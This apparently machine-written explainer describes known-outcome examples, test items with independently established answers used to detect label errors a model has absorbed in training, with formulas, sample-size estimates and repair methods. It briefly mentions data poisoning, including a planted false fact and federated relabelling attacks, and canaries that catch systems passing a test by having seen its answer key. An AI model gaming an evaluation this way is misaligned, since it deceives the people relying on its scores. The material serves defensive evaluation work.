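# Known-outcome examples as a test for errors learned in training

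## What is a known-outcome example, and what does it mean for a model to learn an error?

A known-outcome example is a test question for a machine-learning model whose correct answer somebody has established without relying on the model's training labels. Because the answer is independent of those labels, developers can use such questions to find out whether the model has learned mistakes from its training data. Training sets contain thousands to billions of items. People and programs produce the answers in bulk, and nobody checks more than a fraction of them. Establishing the answers to a few hundred test questions with certainty takes much less work than checking a whole training set.

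### How a model learns from labels

In supervised training, a model learns from examples that each pair an input with a label, the answer the model should give for that input. The input might be a photograph and the label "cat". The model outputs a probability for each possible answer, and the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the label. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is computed for one example as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the label. This loss is about 0.11 if the model gave the label a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave 1%.

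A training step takes a batch of examples and computes how the loss on them would change if each of the model's internal numbers moved slightly. It then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A batch often has between 32 and 1,024 examples, according to *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018). Training usually goes through the whole data set several times, and each pass is called an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point during training.

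A training step raises the probability of the label an example carries, whether or not that label is correct. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", the step raises the probability of "dog" for that photograph.

A model can also fit its training examples without getting better at new ones. To detect this, developers test the model on a held-out set of examples that it never trains on. The held-out set normally comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same kinds of wrong labels.

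### Untrusted labels and independent answers

Labels are untrusted when nobody has verified them, whether they came from crowd workers, a script or another AI model. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used human labels for a standard collection of small photographs. Of those labels, 9%, 17% or 40% were wrong, depending on which annotators' answers the data set kept. An injected error is a wrong label or false statement that has entered the training data, either by accident or deliberately. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, for example, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) deliberately planted the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin" in a training corpus.

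An example is known-outcome if its answer comes from a source that doesn't inherit the suspect labeller's mistakes. That source can be a proof checker, a laboratory measurement or an expert who works the problem out from scratch. Asking the same labeller again doesn't help, and neither does polling five labellers who share the same bias. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) warn in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* that pooling the answers of annotators who share a systematic bias may amplify it.

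### A labeller with a blind spot

Suppose a model learns to judge mathematical proofs by training on 10,000 proof steps, each of which an untrusted labeller has marked valid or invalid. The labeller is wrong 60% of the time in one category of 400 steps (say, those that exchange the order of two limits, which is only sometimes legitimate). All the other labels are right. The training set therefore contains about 240 injected errors, or 2.4% of its labels.

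The developer does not know about the bad category but has 300 known-outcome examples, drawn at random from the same kinds of step. The category makes up 4% of steps, so about 12 of the 300 should fall into it. Some proof steps are hard, so even a model trained only on correct labels would get 3% of the examples wrong, or about 9 of the 300.

An ordinary held-out set could mislead this developer if the same labeller had marked it. Within the bad category, a model that judged every step correctly would match the labels only 40% of the time, so it would score lower than a model that got every step wrong, which would match them 60% of the time.

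### Wrong, memorised, absorbed

Three claims about those 240 labels are easy to confuse: that they are wrong, that the model has memorised them, and that the model has absorbed them.

Whether a label is wrong is settled before training starts, and the model's behaviour on its training set soon becomes a poor guide to it. In the noisiest of the photograph sets, Li and colleagues audited a sample of 5,000 training examples, 39.4% of which had wrong labels. After two epochs, the model's answer differed from the label on 39.5% of the sample, close to the true error rate. After forty epochs, it differed on only 0.6%. The labels hadn't changed, but the model now reproduced nearly all of them, including the wrong ones, so a low training loss was no evidence that the labels were correct. The researchers could still flag between 31% and 72% of the wrong labels at that stage, depending on the data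 set, with few false alarms, by examining the pattern of changes that training on each label would make to the network.

A memorised error is a wrong label that the model reproduces only on the training example that carried it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use a definition of memorisation that makes the idea measurable. Train the model many times with a given example in the data and many times without it, and subtract:

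memorisation = P(model gives the example its label, when trained with it) − P(model gives the example its label, when trained without it)

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". A model can learn to answer "chair" for this photograph if it trained on it, but would never do so otherwise. If the probabilities of that answer were 95% with training on the photograph and 0% without, the score would be 0.95. A typical cat photograph labelled "cat" scores near zero, because a model can learn the answer from the other cat photographs. Feldman and Zhang also found high scores on unusual but correctly labelled images, so a high score is not by itself a sign of error. They found that removing the heavily memorised examples from a large image collection reduced test accuracy more than removing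 the same number at random.

A model can memorise errors with almost no harm to its other answers. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small language model on 40,000 four-digit additions after replacing 5% of the sums with random wrong ones. By the end, the model reproduced nearly all of the false sums and correctly answered nearly all of the additions it had never seen. Around step 4,000, it gave the correct answer to almost every mislabelled addition, although those answers had never appeared in its training data. It began to switch to the false answers only after step 5,000. Even then, the researchers could often find the correct digit in the model's intermediate computations, as if it still worked out the true sum before giving the false one. Du and colleagues expect this pattern to stop holding at higher error rates. Correct answers don't always come first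 either, since Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, saw networks fit wrong labels slightly earlier than right ones at the very start of training.

An absorbed error is an injected error that the model repeats on inputs it was not trained on. Feldman and Zhang's subtraction can also measure this if the model is scored on a different example from the one that is included in or left out of training. A single training example usually has very little effect on the model's answers to other examples. But in the same image collection, they found 1,641 pairs in which one memorised training image noticeably raised the model's accuracy on one test image, and in most of the pairs the two images visibly resembled each other. A mislabelled training image could presumably lower accuracy on similar images in the same way, so whether an error is only memorised or also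 absorbed depends on how many look-alikes the bad example has.

It depends even more on whether the errors are consistent with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained language models from scratch on mathematics problems with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. He then measured the probability the models gave to the right solution, as a share of the total for the right solution and every wrong one the error generator could have written. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. On problems absent from training, models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters scored between 54.5% and 56.8% when the wrong solutions contained random errors, a modest preference for the right solution. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the preference disappeared, with scores between 49.3%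 and 50.7%. In a related experiment with smaller models, the models favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. The right answer still had an advantage against one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

This matters for the proof steps because "valid" and "invalid" are the only two labels. A random error in a four-digit sum can produce any of thousands of values, so no single wrong value is likely to appear often, whereas a proof step has only one possible wrong verdict. Suppose the model can recognise the bad category, but nothing about a step shows whether the labeller got that particular one wrong. A model that matches the frequencies in its data will then give the wrong verdict a 60% probability on every step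 in the category, including new ones, and so it will answer all of them wrongly. If the labeller had been wrong only 40% of the time, the training set would still have contained 160 wrong labels, but the same model would have answered every new step correctly.

Real models are more complicated than that, but the arithmetic explains why the number of wrong labels is a poor predictor of what a model learns from them.

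A known-outcome example that the model has never trained on tests for absorption. It doesn't show which labels are wrong, and it can't detect memorisation. A model that had memorised all 240 bad labels but absorbed none of them would make about 9 mistakes on the 300 examples, the same as a cleanly trained model. If the developer instead gives the 300 questions to the labeller, the result is evidence about the labels but doesn't show what the model learned from them.

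A model can also answer a new input wrongly without having absorbed an error. Some wrong answers are ordinary mistakes of the kind a model trained on correct labels also makes. Others are caused by wrong labels but don't repeat the error in them. Liu and Lu trained small networks on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) with up to 80% of the training labels replaced at random. The networks did badly on new problems, but when Liu and Lu reduced each one to the dominant repeating pattern in its neurons, it solved new problems almost perfectly. The networks had learned the correct rule, but the memorised random labels interfered with it. Because those labels were random, they contained no false rule to learn.

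### Four other things called canaries

Some authors call known-outcome examples canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. The word has at least four other uses in the field.

The best-known example is a secret string planted in the training data. Carlini and colleagues insert a random sentence, such as "The random number is 281265017", and then check whether the model assigns that number a higher probability than the other numbers that could have filled its place. Their measure, exposure, is log₂ of the number of candidates minus log₂ of the secret's rank among them. With 10,000 possible four-digit codes, a code that ranks first has an exposure of 13.3, and one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1. The test is meant to detect privacy risks, since a model that outputs the planted secret might also output a customer's card number. The results depend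 on how the test is designed. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found that when the training input already displayed the code, models learned to copy it and could not recall it once it was removed from the input, even after many repetitions in training.

Data owners can use the same technique to test whether a model has used their data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, note that if an owner attaches an identifier picked at random from a million, and a model later ranks that identifier first, the chance of that happening by coincidence is at most one in a million. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, use false statements as canaries, such as "The sun rises from the west". They put the canary among private examples in a model's prompt and look for signs of it in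 the output. Although the statement looks like an injected error, they don't test whether it makes the model get the sunrise wrong.

A marker string is used for the opposite purpose, to keep documents out of training. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a unique string in its files so that developers can filter them out. Other benchmarks copied the idea. A LessWrong post, *reasons to care about canary strings*, lists five prominent models that can reproduce the BIG-bench string, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and concludes that it's unclear whether the scheme has worked. The benchmark *AgentFairBench* (2026) puts its marker both in a public repository and on every item of an unpublished test set. If a model reproduces the marker even though its developers never had access to the repository, that is a sign that the private items have leaked.

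A third kind of canary is meant to detect cheating. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes test cases with a deliberately wrong reference answer. Honest work should never produce that answer, so a system that "passes" may have seen the answer key. Wahi adds that a system can also pass by coincidence or because of a scoring bug.

Known-outcome examples are most similar to what Braylan and colleagues call honeypot questions, the test items that employers hide among annotators' ordinary work. Honeypot questions also have trusted answers, but they test the annotator instead of a model.

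The warning sign with a known-outcome example is a wrong answer to a question that a well-trained model could have worked out, whereas with a secret string or a marker it is that the model reproduces what somebody planted. Deliberately mislabelled examples are a third tool, which developers add to see what a wrong label looks like during training.

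## How does a known-outcome example expose an absorbed error, and should the model train on it?

A known-outcome example exposes an absorbed error when the model gets it wrong by repeating a mistake it learned from similar training examples. The test works only if the model hasn't trained on the known-outcome example itself. A model trained on the correct answer will get that example right whether it has dropped the mistake or only memorised that one answer and still makes the mistake elsewhere. Developers therefore do best to hold out the examples they measure with, and to use separate ones if they also want trusted answers in the training data.

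### How similar examples determine the answer

Training on one example changes a model's answers to others, which is why a model can answer inputs it has never seen. An example's gradient measures how fast its loss changes with each of the model's internal numbers. A training step on example A moves those numbers in the direction opposite to A's gradient. This lowers the loss on another example B if B's gradient points in a similar direction to A's, and raises it if B's gradient points the opposite way.

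Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, worked out what this means for an ordinary layered network. In each layer, the benefit to B of a step on A is proportional to a product:

benefit to B ∝ (similarity of the two inputs, as the layer receives them) × (similarity of the two error signals)

The error signal is the correction that the loss passes back to the layer, and it depends on the label. If two similar inputs, A and B, have the same label, their error signals are also similar, so a training step on either one improves the model's answer to the other. If their labels conflict, the second factor is negative, and a step on A makes the answer to B worse. If the inputs have little in common, the first factor is close to zero, and A's label has little effect on the model's answer to B.

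The model's judgment of a new proof step that exchanges two limits depends mostly on the training steps that also exchange two limits. How many of those have to be wrong before the model misjudges the new step?

Take a group of n training examples so alike that the model treats them all the same way, and suppose there are only two possible answers. A share r of the examples has the wrong label. If the model gives the true answer a probability p, its total cross-entropy loss on the group is

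L(p) = −n(1 − r) ln p − nr ln(1 − p)

The first term comes from the correctly labelled examples and the second from the mislabelled ones. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero. That happens when (1 − r)/p = r/(1 − p), which gives

p = 1 − r

The best fit thus gives the truth a probability equal to the share of correct labels. The margin is how far the model's score for one answer exceeds its score for the best alternative. Classifiers normally work with scores on a logarithmic scale, so the margin of the true answer is

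margin = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln((1 − r) / r)

The margin is 2.2 when 10% of the labels are wrong, 0.41 at 40%, zero at 50%, and −0.41 at 60%. A negative margin means the model scores the wrong answer higher than the right one. The margin doesn't depend on the group's size n, so 240 wrong labels among 400 examples have the same effect as 24,000 among 40,000.

In the proof-step category, where the wrong share is 60%, the model therefore misjudges all 12 or so of the developer's known-outcome examples. It also makes ordinary mistakes on the other 288, so it gets about 21 of the 300 wrong instead of about 9.

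With more than two possible answers, the correct answer only has to be more common than the most common wrong one. If there are ten answers and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine, the correct answer remains the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong. If every error is the same wrong answer, that threshold drops to 50%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, tested both cases on images of handwritten digits, at eleven levels of label corruption from none to total. Averaged over those levels, the network's test error was 12.9% when the corrupted labels were random and 50.1% when each digit had one fixed wrong label.

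The same threshold applies to an attacker. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained a model to recognise simple sketches with data from ten simulated devices, some of which relabelled one kind of sketch as another. The attack became effective only when the attacker relabelled most sketches of that kind.

### What happens if the model trains on the known answers

Suppose the developer adds k known-outcome examples from the same group to the training data, with their correct labels. The number of wrong labels stays at rn, but the group now has n + k members, so the wrong share falls to

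rn / (n + k)

This is below one half as soon as k exceeds n(2r − 1). In the proof-step category, with n = 400 and r = 0.6, the threshold is 80:

| Trained-in examples in the category | Wrong share | Margin of the true verdict | Model's verdict on a new step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | −0.41 | wrong |
| 12 | 58.3% | −0.33 | wrong |
| 80 | 50.0% | 0 | undecided |
| 200 | 40.0% | +0.41 | right |

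With more than 80 known-outcome examples in its training data, the model answers correctly. Training on the examples corrects the error they were meant to measure, so the developer sees a clean result and has no reason to suspect the labeller. If the labeller has a second blind spot in a category the examples don't include, the model will still absorb it.

A developer who draws the examples at random is unlikely to reach 80 by accident, because the category makes up only 4% of steps and reaching 80 would take about 2,000 examples in all. But developers often repeat trusted examples in the training data to give them more weight. If the model sees each of the 12 seven times as often as an ordinary example, they count as 84, which is enough to change the verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues repeated their trusted examples when they trained on a million clothing photographs from online shops, because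 this improved the results.

The formula assumes that the model treats the trained-in examples and their look-alikes as one group. But a flexible model can memorise the correct verdict on each of the 12 trained-in steps, just as models memorise wrong labels, and keep giving the wrong verdict on every other step of that kind. Its loss on the 12 would then fall to almost zero while the absorbed error remained.

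How much of the dilution happens in practice seems to vary a lot. As a baseline, Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks on a plain mixture of trusted and corrupted labels. By the formula, raising the trusted share of the data from 5% to 25% should reduce the average error under one-way corruption from about 47% to about 33%. On film reviews, the error fell from 49% to 39%, fairly close to the prediction. On a standard ten-class set of small photographs, it fell only from 53.3% to 52.7%. One possible reason is that the photograph network memorised the trusted labels without applying them to similar pictures, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

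A model that correctly answers an example it was trained on may therefore still have the error, or may have lost it. The developer can find out which only by testing the model on similar examples that it has not trained on.

### A signal that fades and one that lasts

Known-outcome examples that the model trains on do give some information during training. Early on, a network mostly learns patterns that many examples share, and it memorises exceptions later, as Du and colleagues saw with their false sums. In the bad category of proof steps, the correctly labelled example is the exception. The model at first judges that step as it judges the rest of the category, contradicting the label, until it memorises the label.

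In the noisiest photograph set of Li and colleagues, the model's disagreement with its labels had all but vanished by the fortieth epoch. The same happened at every other level of label error that they tried on the ten-class collection. The first two columns of results below give the share of training examples on which the model's answer differed from the label. The last gives its errors on separate test photographs with correct labels:

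| Wrong labels in the audited sample | Differs from label, epoch 2 | Differs from label, epoch 40 | Errors on test photographs, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% | 51.9% |

The early disagreement was close to the true share of wrong labels in every set. By epoch 40, a developer could not have told the worst data from the best by looking only at the training set, though the damage was still visible on the held-out photographs.

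Not all of that damage is absorbed error. In the bottom row, the wrong labels were random, so the truth was still the most common label for each kind of picture, and a model that learned only shared patterns would have answered nearly everything correctly. After two epochs the model seems to have done this, since it disagreed with the labels about as often as they were wrong. It then memorised the random labels, which made its answers to other pictures worse, much as in Liu and Lu's modular arithmetic. Held-out examples can reveal both this harm and the harm from absorbed errors.

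The early reading also has weaknesses, because a model that has trained for only two epochs disagrees with correct labels it has not yet learned. At that point, Li and colleagues found disagreement on 8.8% of examples in a harder collection with 100 classes and no added errors, and on 27% in another set where 5.2% of labels were wrong. A developer who monitors examples the model trains on has to check them after the model has learned the ordinary cases but before it has memorised the exceptions, and the training loss does not show exactly when that period begins and ends.

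Early answers are also a poor guide where the wrong labels are in the majority. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, warn of this problem in methods that repair labels by blending them with the model's own early predictions. If those predictions are wrong, each round of correction makes the labels worse, and the next round starts from the worse labels. Their method changes labels only after training has settled, and it removed about a quarter of the label errors on average without using any trusted answers. Waiting would not obviously help in the proof-step category, though, because the model's settled predictions there repeat the labeller's error.

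Readings from held-out examples stay useful, but they depend on which examples are held out. Li and colleagues added visual noise to their held-out photographs and left the training data unchanged. Disagreement then overstated the share of wrong training labels by 13 to 19 percentage points on the ten-class collection and by 23 to 46 points on the 100-class one. Known-outcome examples that are harder or messier than the training data could likewise overstate the errors a model has absorbed.

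### Averaging the margin over training

A developer can keep the early signal by recording it as training goes along. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, did this in order to find wrong labels in data sets where nobody had verified anything. After each epoch they recorded the margin of every training example's own label, meaning the score for that label minus the highest score for any other. They then averaged over the T epochs of training:

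area under the margin = (1/T) × (margin after epoch 1 + … + margin after epoch T)

Suppose a picture of a bird is labelled "dog". Training on that picture raises its score for "dog", but training on all the correctly labelled birds raises its score for "bird". For much of training the score for "bird" is higher, so the margin of the label is negative and the average is low. For a typical dog labelled "dog", training on other dogs raises the score for its label, so the average is high. Averaging matters because the margin fluctuates from epoch to epoch. When Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of one correctly labelled picture and one mislabelled picture, the margins crossed several times, but their running averages separated after a few epochs.

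A cutoff of zero doesn't reliably separate wrong labels from correct ones, because an unusual picture with a correct label can also have a negative average. When 40% of the labels in the 100-class collection were wrong, up to 40% of the correctly labelled pictures had negative averages. To set a better cutoff, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a random sample of training pictures, assigning them to an invented extra class, and trained as usual. The network can learn these labels only by memorising the pictures, so their averages show what to expect from memorised wrong labels. For a data set with c real classes, the sample is one picture in every c + 1, which makes the invented class about as large as a real one.

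The cut-off is the 99th percentile of the averages in the invented class, and the method flags every ordinary example at or below it. The researchers stopped training before the step size first drops, because the network memorises most of the hard cases after that. They then repeated the run with a different invented class so they could judge the pictures they had put in the first one. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as training one normal network.

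When the wrong labels were random and numerous, the method's precision (the share of flagged labels that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that it flagged) were both consistently at least 90%. With 40% of the labels wrong in the ten-class collection, removing the flagged pictures and retraining reduced the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. A network trained on only the correct labels had a test error of 9.7%.

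The method did much worse on consistent errors, and the margin formula explains why. Pleiss and colleagues consider a data set in which 40% of birds are labelled "dog" and the rest are labelled correctly. The best fit gives a bird a 60% probability of "bird" and 40% of "dog", so a wrong "dog" label has a margin of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. With ten real classes, about one picture in eleven is in the invented class, so a bird given that label has a much lower margin, about −1.8. This makes the cut-off too low to catch most of the wrong "dog" labels. In the experiment, recall dropped when 30% or 40% of labels were wrong in this one-directional way. At 40%, removing the flagged pictures reduced the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%.

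When more than half of the labels in a category are wrong, the method treats the correct labels as the mistakes. In the proof-step category, for example, it would flag correct verdicts, which have a margin of −0.41, rather than wrong ones, which have a margin of +0.41. Any score that compares a label with the labels of similar examples has this problem, because it can detect only that an example differs from most of those similar to it.

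A low average margin naturally suggests that an untrusted label is wrong, but if the developer has established the label independently, the label cannot be the problem, and the developer has reason to suspect the look-alikes instead. A developer who trains on some known-outcome examples can still get some use out of them this way, because the average reflects the early epochs even after the model has memorised the answer. However, an unusual but correctly labelled example also scores low, so one low average is weak evidence of an error in the look-alikes, and the dilution from training on the examples remains.

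### Reading wrong labels after the model has memorised them

Averaged margins require records from the whole training run, which a developer who receives only a finished model doesn't have. The label-swap audit needs only the finished model and its training examples. Li and colleagues used it to flag wrong labels after forty epochs of training. It works because fitting a label shrinks its gradient without erasing the gradient's pattern.

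For an example whose label the model gives a probability p, the gradient has the form

gradient = −(1 − p) × (direction in which the label gains on its alternatives)

As the model memorises the label, p approaches 1 and the first factor, 1 − p, approaches zero. The loss and everything that depends on the gradient's size shrink too. The audit divides the absolute value of each gradient entry by the sum of all the absolute values. This cancels 1 − p, so the result shows where in the network training on the example would make changes.

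That pattern depends on both the input and the label. A cat labeled "dog" activates the network as other cats do but produces the error signal for "dog", so its pattern resembles neither the average dog's nor the average cat's. The audit finds the other class that the example most resembles, recomputes the pattern as if the example had that label, and checks whether the new pattern fits its class better than the old one fitted the original class. If it does, the audit flags the label as wrong, without using a threshold or trusted answers.

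On the photograph set with 39.4% wrong labels, the audit flagged 28.9% of the examples, and 97% of the flagged labels were wrong. When Li and colleagues removed the flagged examples and retrained the model, test accuracy rose from 72% to 89%.

Plausible mistakes are harder to catch. In the 100-class collection, the audit found 54% of the wrong labels that named something quite different from the object, but only 28% of those that named a close relative, such as one kind of tree for another. It was also much weaker on text. In a news data set with 37.4% wrong labels, it flagged 1% or less of the examples with one language model and between 5% and 8% with another. Because the audit examines labels, it cannot establish what the model will answer on a new input, so the developer still needs held-out examples to test that.

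### Wrong labels planted to test robustness

Deliberately mislabelled examples have another use that is easy to mistake for this one. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant wrong labels to test defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Developers usually evaluate a defence by counting how many attacks on ordinary test pictures succeed. This gives an average, but Jung and Szyller wanted to find the weakest points.

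They first train a reference model and find training pictures that it classifies correctly by only a small margin. They replace each picture's label with the reference model's second choice, so that a cat might be labeled "dog", and train the defended model on these mislabeled pictures, called canaries. For each canary that the defended model has learned to mislabel, they search for a small change to the picture, at most 8 of 255 brightness levels at any point, that makes the model give the correct label.

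When canaries made up 1% of the training set, a model with one widely used defence learned 67% of their wrong labels. Small changes restored the true answer for 91% of the learned canaries, while ordinary attacks succeeded on only 37% of normal pictures. Two other defences looked about equally strong under ordinary attacks but differed more on this test, where small changes restored 89% of the learned canaries for one and 64% for the other.

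Part of the gap arises because the researchers chose canaries that were likely to be fragile. But even with random pictures and random wrong labels, on the defence with the lowest figure, small changes restored the correct answer for 52% of the learned canaries, compared with an ordinary attack rate of 39%. This may be because a canary is a memorised error among similar examples with correct labels, so the correct answer is always close by.

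Restoring the right answer to a canary shows that the model's memorised wrong answer was unstable under small changes to the picture. It doesn't reveal errors already in the training data, because the test covers only the wrong labels that the tester added. The canaries must also be in the training data, whereas a known-outcome example has a correct label and works best outside it.

### Using trusted answers for repair

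Trusted examples can also help developers remove the absorbed errors they find. The methods below use these examples in more sophisticated ways than adding them to the training set.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their method gold loss correction. They first train a network on the untrusted labels alone, then run it on the trusted examples, which were not in its training data. For each true class, they average the probability the network assigns to each label. If it assigns trusted cat examples 70% "cat" and 30% "dog" on average, the method estimates that 30% of cats in the untrusted data are labeled "dog". The averages for all classes form a table of corruption rates.

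They then train a second network, using this table to adjust its predictions before the loss compares them with the untrusted labels. A confident "cat" becomes an expectation of 70% "cat" labels and 30% "dog" labels. Because the adjusted prediction already accounts for some "dog" labels on cats, these labels no longer train the network to call cats dogs. The network also trains on the trusted examples, without this correction.

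With 5% of the ten-class photographs trusted and one-way corruption in the rest, this correction reduced the average test error from 53.3% to 6.6%. Training on the trusted photographs alone gave 39.6%. The gain was smaller when the wrong labels came from a weak classifier rather than a fixed rule. In that case, correction reduced the error from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1% of the data trusted, and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 10% trusted.

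The correction uses one corruption rate for each pair of classes, which assumes that the labeller's chance of a mistake depends only on the true answer. That assumption fails for the proof steps, because every mistake is in one category. If the mistakes fall equally on valid and invalid steps, the table will show an error rate of about 2.4% for both verdicts. But 60% of the labels in that category are wrong, so the best fit after correcting for 2.4% gives the truth a probability of 39.5% there, slightly lower than the 40% without any correction. Only the second network's direct training on trusted steps could help, and the category has just about 12 of them.

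Ren and colleagues propose a method that weights individual examples. At each training step, the program compares the gradient of each example in the batch with the gradient on a small trusted set. The example's weight is proportional to how well the two gradients agree, and is zero if they conflict. By the product rule above, a mislabelled example loses its weight when the trusted set contains a similar example with the correct label.

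One test used data where 40% of pictures had been mislabeled as a single class, with ten trusted pictures per class. The method raised test accuracy from 59.5% to 86.7%, but normal training followed by some extra steps on the same trusted pictures reached 82.8%. When the errors were random, the trusted set contributed very little. The method reached 86.9%, while assigning weights at random reached 86.1%.

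A third approach is for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. The server cannot inspect the labels, and some of the devices may be hostile. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean data set of its own, which they call the root data set. In each round the server computes the change that this data would produce and compares every device's change with it. A device's trust score is

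trust score = max(0, cosine of the angle between the device's change and the server's change)

A change gets a score of 1 if it points in the same direction as the server's, and 0 if it is at a right angle to it or beyond. The server then rescales all the changes to the same length, so that no device can dominate the average by sending a huge one, and averages them, weighted by score. With fewer than 100 root examples, the model's error on handwritten digits stayed at 4% even when attackers controlled 60% of the devices and adapted their attack to the defence.

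In the sketch-recognition experiment, Perifanis and Pavlidis gave the server 1,000 clean sketches, and the success rate of the relabelling attack fell from 12.6% to 0.8%. The defence gave no protection when every device was hostile, since a weighted average of bad changes is still bad. *KeTS* (2025) reports that the method also becomes vulnerable when the devices' data differ greatly from one another, because the server's clean data then resemble few devices' data. *FoggyTrust* (2026) describes an extension that scores devices in small groups, which helped against devices that manipulated their changes directly but not against wrong labels, because training on wrong labels produces changes that look plausible and agree with one another. A labeller with one narrow blind spot would be even harder to catch this way. If only 4% of a device's examples belong to the mislabelled category, most of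 its change comes from correct labels and points in the right direction.

### Why repair uses up the check

All of these methods adjust the model until it does well on the trusted examples, so doing well on them is no longer evidence that it does well on anything else. Ren and colleagues proved that, with their reweighting method, the loss on the trusted set never rises from one step to the next, as long as the steps are small enough and each one uses the whole set. Under those conditions, the loss can't rise even if the model is getting worse elsewhere. When Hendrycks and colleagues compared this method with their own, reweighting cut the average test error on handwritten digits from 30.6% to 15.4%, but on the 100-class photographs its error was 70.0%, compared with 54.4% for no correction.

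Gold loss correction contains one independent measurement. The first network never trains on the trusted examples, so its table of averages is a held-out measure of what it absorbed, at least class by class. The examples stop being held out only when the second network trains on them. A developer can follow the same order by testing the model on the examples, recording the result, and only then using them for repair.

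To check whether the repair worked, the developer needs other known-outcome examples that played no part in it. Overlaps can be easy to miss. Perifanis and Pavlidis kept the server's 1,000 clean sketches apart from the 5,000 they used to evaluate the final model, but they report that about 80% of those 5,000 had been in the starting model's training data. They consider the evaluation sound for comparing defences, because every run had the same advantage. Its results would be a poor estimate of accuracy on sketches the model had never seen.

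An example can also lose its independence without entering the training data. If a developer tries ten repairs and keeps the one that scores best on the held-out examples, part of its score may be luck on those particular questions. The same happens more slowly when a developer uses these examples to choose a checkpoint or set a threshold.

Trusted answers are expensive, and keeping separate sets for repair and testing leaves fewer of them for each. If the developer with 300 proof steps uses half for repair and holds out the other half, only about six of the held-out steps will come from the category that the labeller gets wrong.

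## How many known-outcome examples are needed, and how should they be chosen?

A few hundred known-outcome examples drawn at random will usually reveal an error learned in training if it affects several per cent of a model's inputs. Finding an error that affects a few inputs in a thousand takes thousands of random examples, or a handful from the affected category if the developer can guess which one it is. These numbers assume that the known answers are correct, but audits of widely used test sets have found many errors in them.

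### The chance of at least one failure

Take a model that has absorbed errors on a share f of its inputs and answers everything else correctly. One randomly drawn example misses the errors with probability 1 − f, and n independent examples all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Therefore

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of including at least one input affected by the errors, a test needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) randomly chosen examples, where f is the fraction of inputs affected. This is close to 3/f when f is small, so the test needs about 75 examples if the errors affect 4% of inputs, 300 if they affect 1%, and 3,000 if they affect 0.1%.

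The formula assumes that a single failure proves the model learned an error in training. This assumption holds only for models that never make ordinary mistakes, and few such models exist.

### Allowing for ordinary mistakes

Because models also make ordinary mistakes, the developer has to compare the suspect model's failure rate with the rate expected without the injected errors. The cleanest way to get the expected rate is a control run, a second training run that is identical except that correct data replaces the suspect data.

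Suppose the control model fails 5% of the time and the suspect model 8%. The developer wants to raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, and to notice a real difference 80% of the time (statisticians call this second figure the power of the test). If each model answers its own separate set of examples, the number needed per model is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

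where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.842 from the 80%. This gives about 830 examples per model. Smaller gaps get expensive quickly, because the gap is squared: telling 5% from 6.5% takes about 3,000.

There is seldom a good reason to use separate sets, though. If both models answer the same examples, the hard ones trip up both and cancel out of the comparison. Only the examples on which the models disagree matter. Let b be the share that only the suspect model fails and c the share that only the control fails. The term in square brackets then becomes b + c − (b − c)², and the number needed depends on how many of the control's mistakes the suspect model repeats:

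| Control's mistakes that the suspect model repeats | Only the suspect fails | Only the control fails | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0% | 0% | about 200 |
| Half | 5.5% | 2.5% | about 540 |
| As many as chance would produce | 7.6% | 4.6% | about 830 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this reduction "free" and recommends paired comparison wherever practicable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the reduction on more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models. When each model answered each question once, pairing typically halved the variance of the difference, approximately, which would bring the 830 down to roughly 415. The reduction should be larger for a control run, because two runs of the same training recipe should resemble each other more than two arbitrary models.

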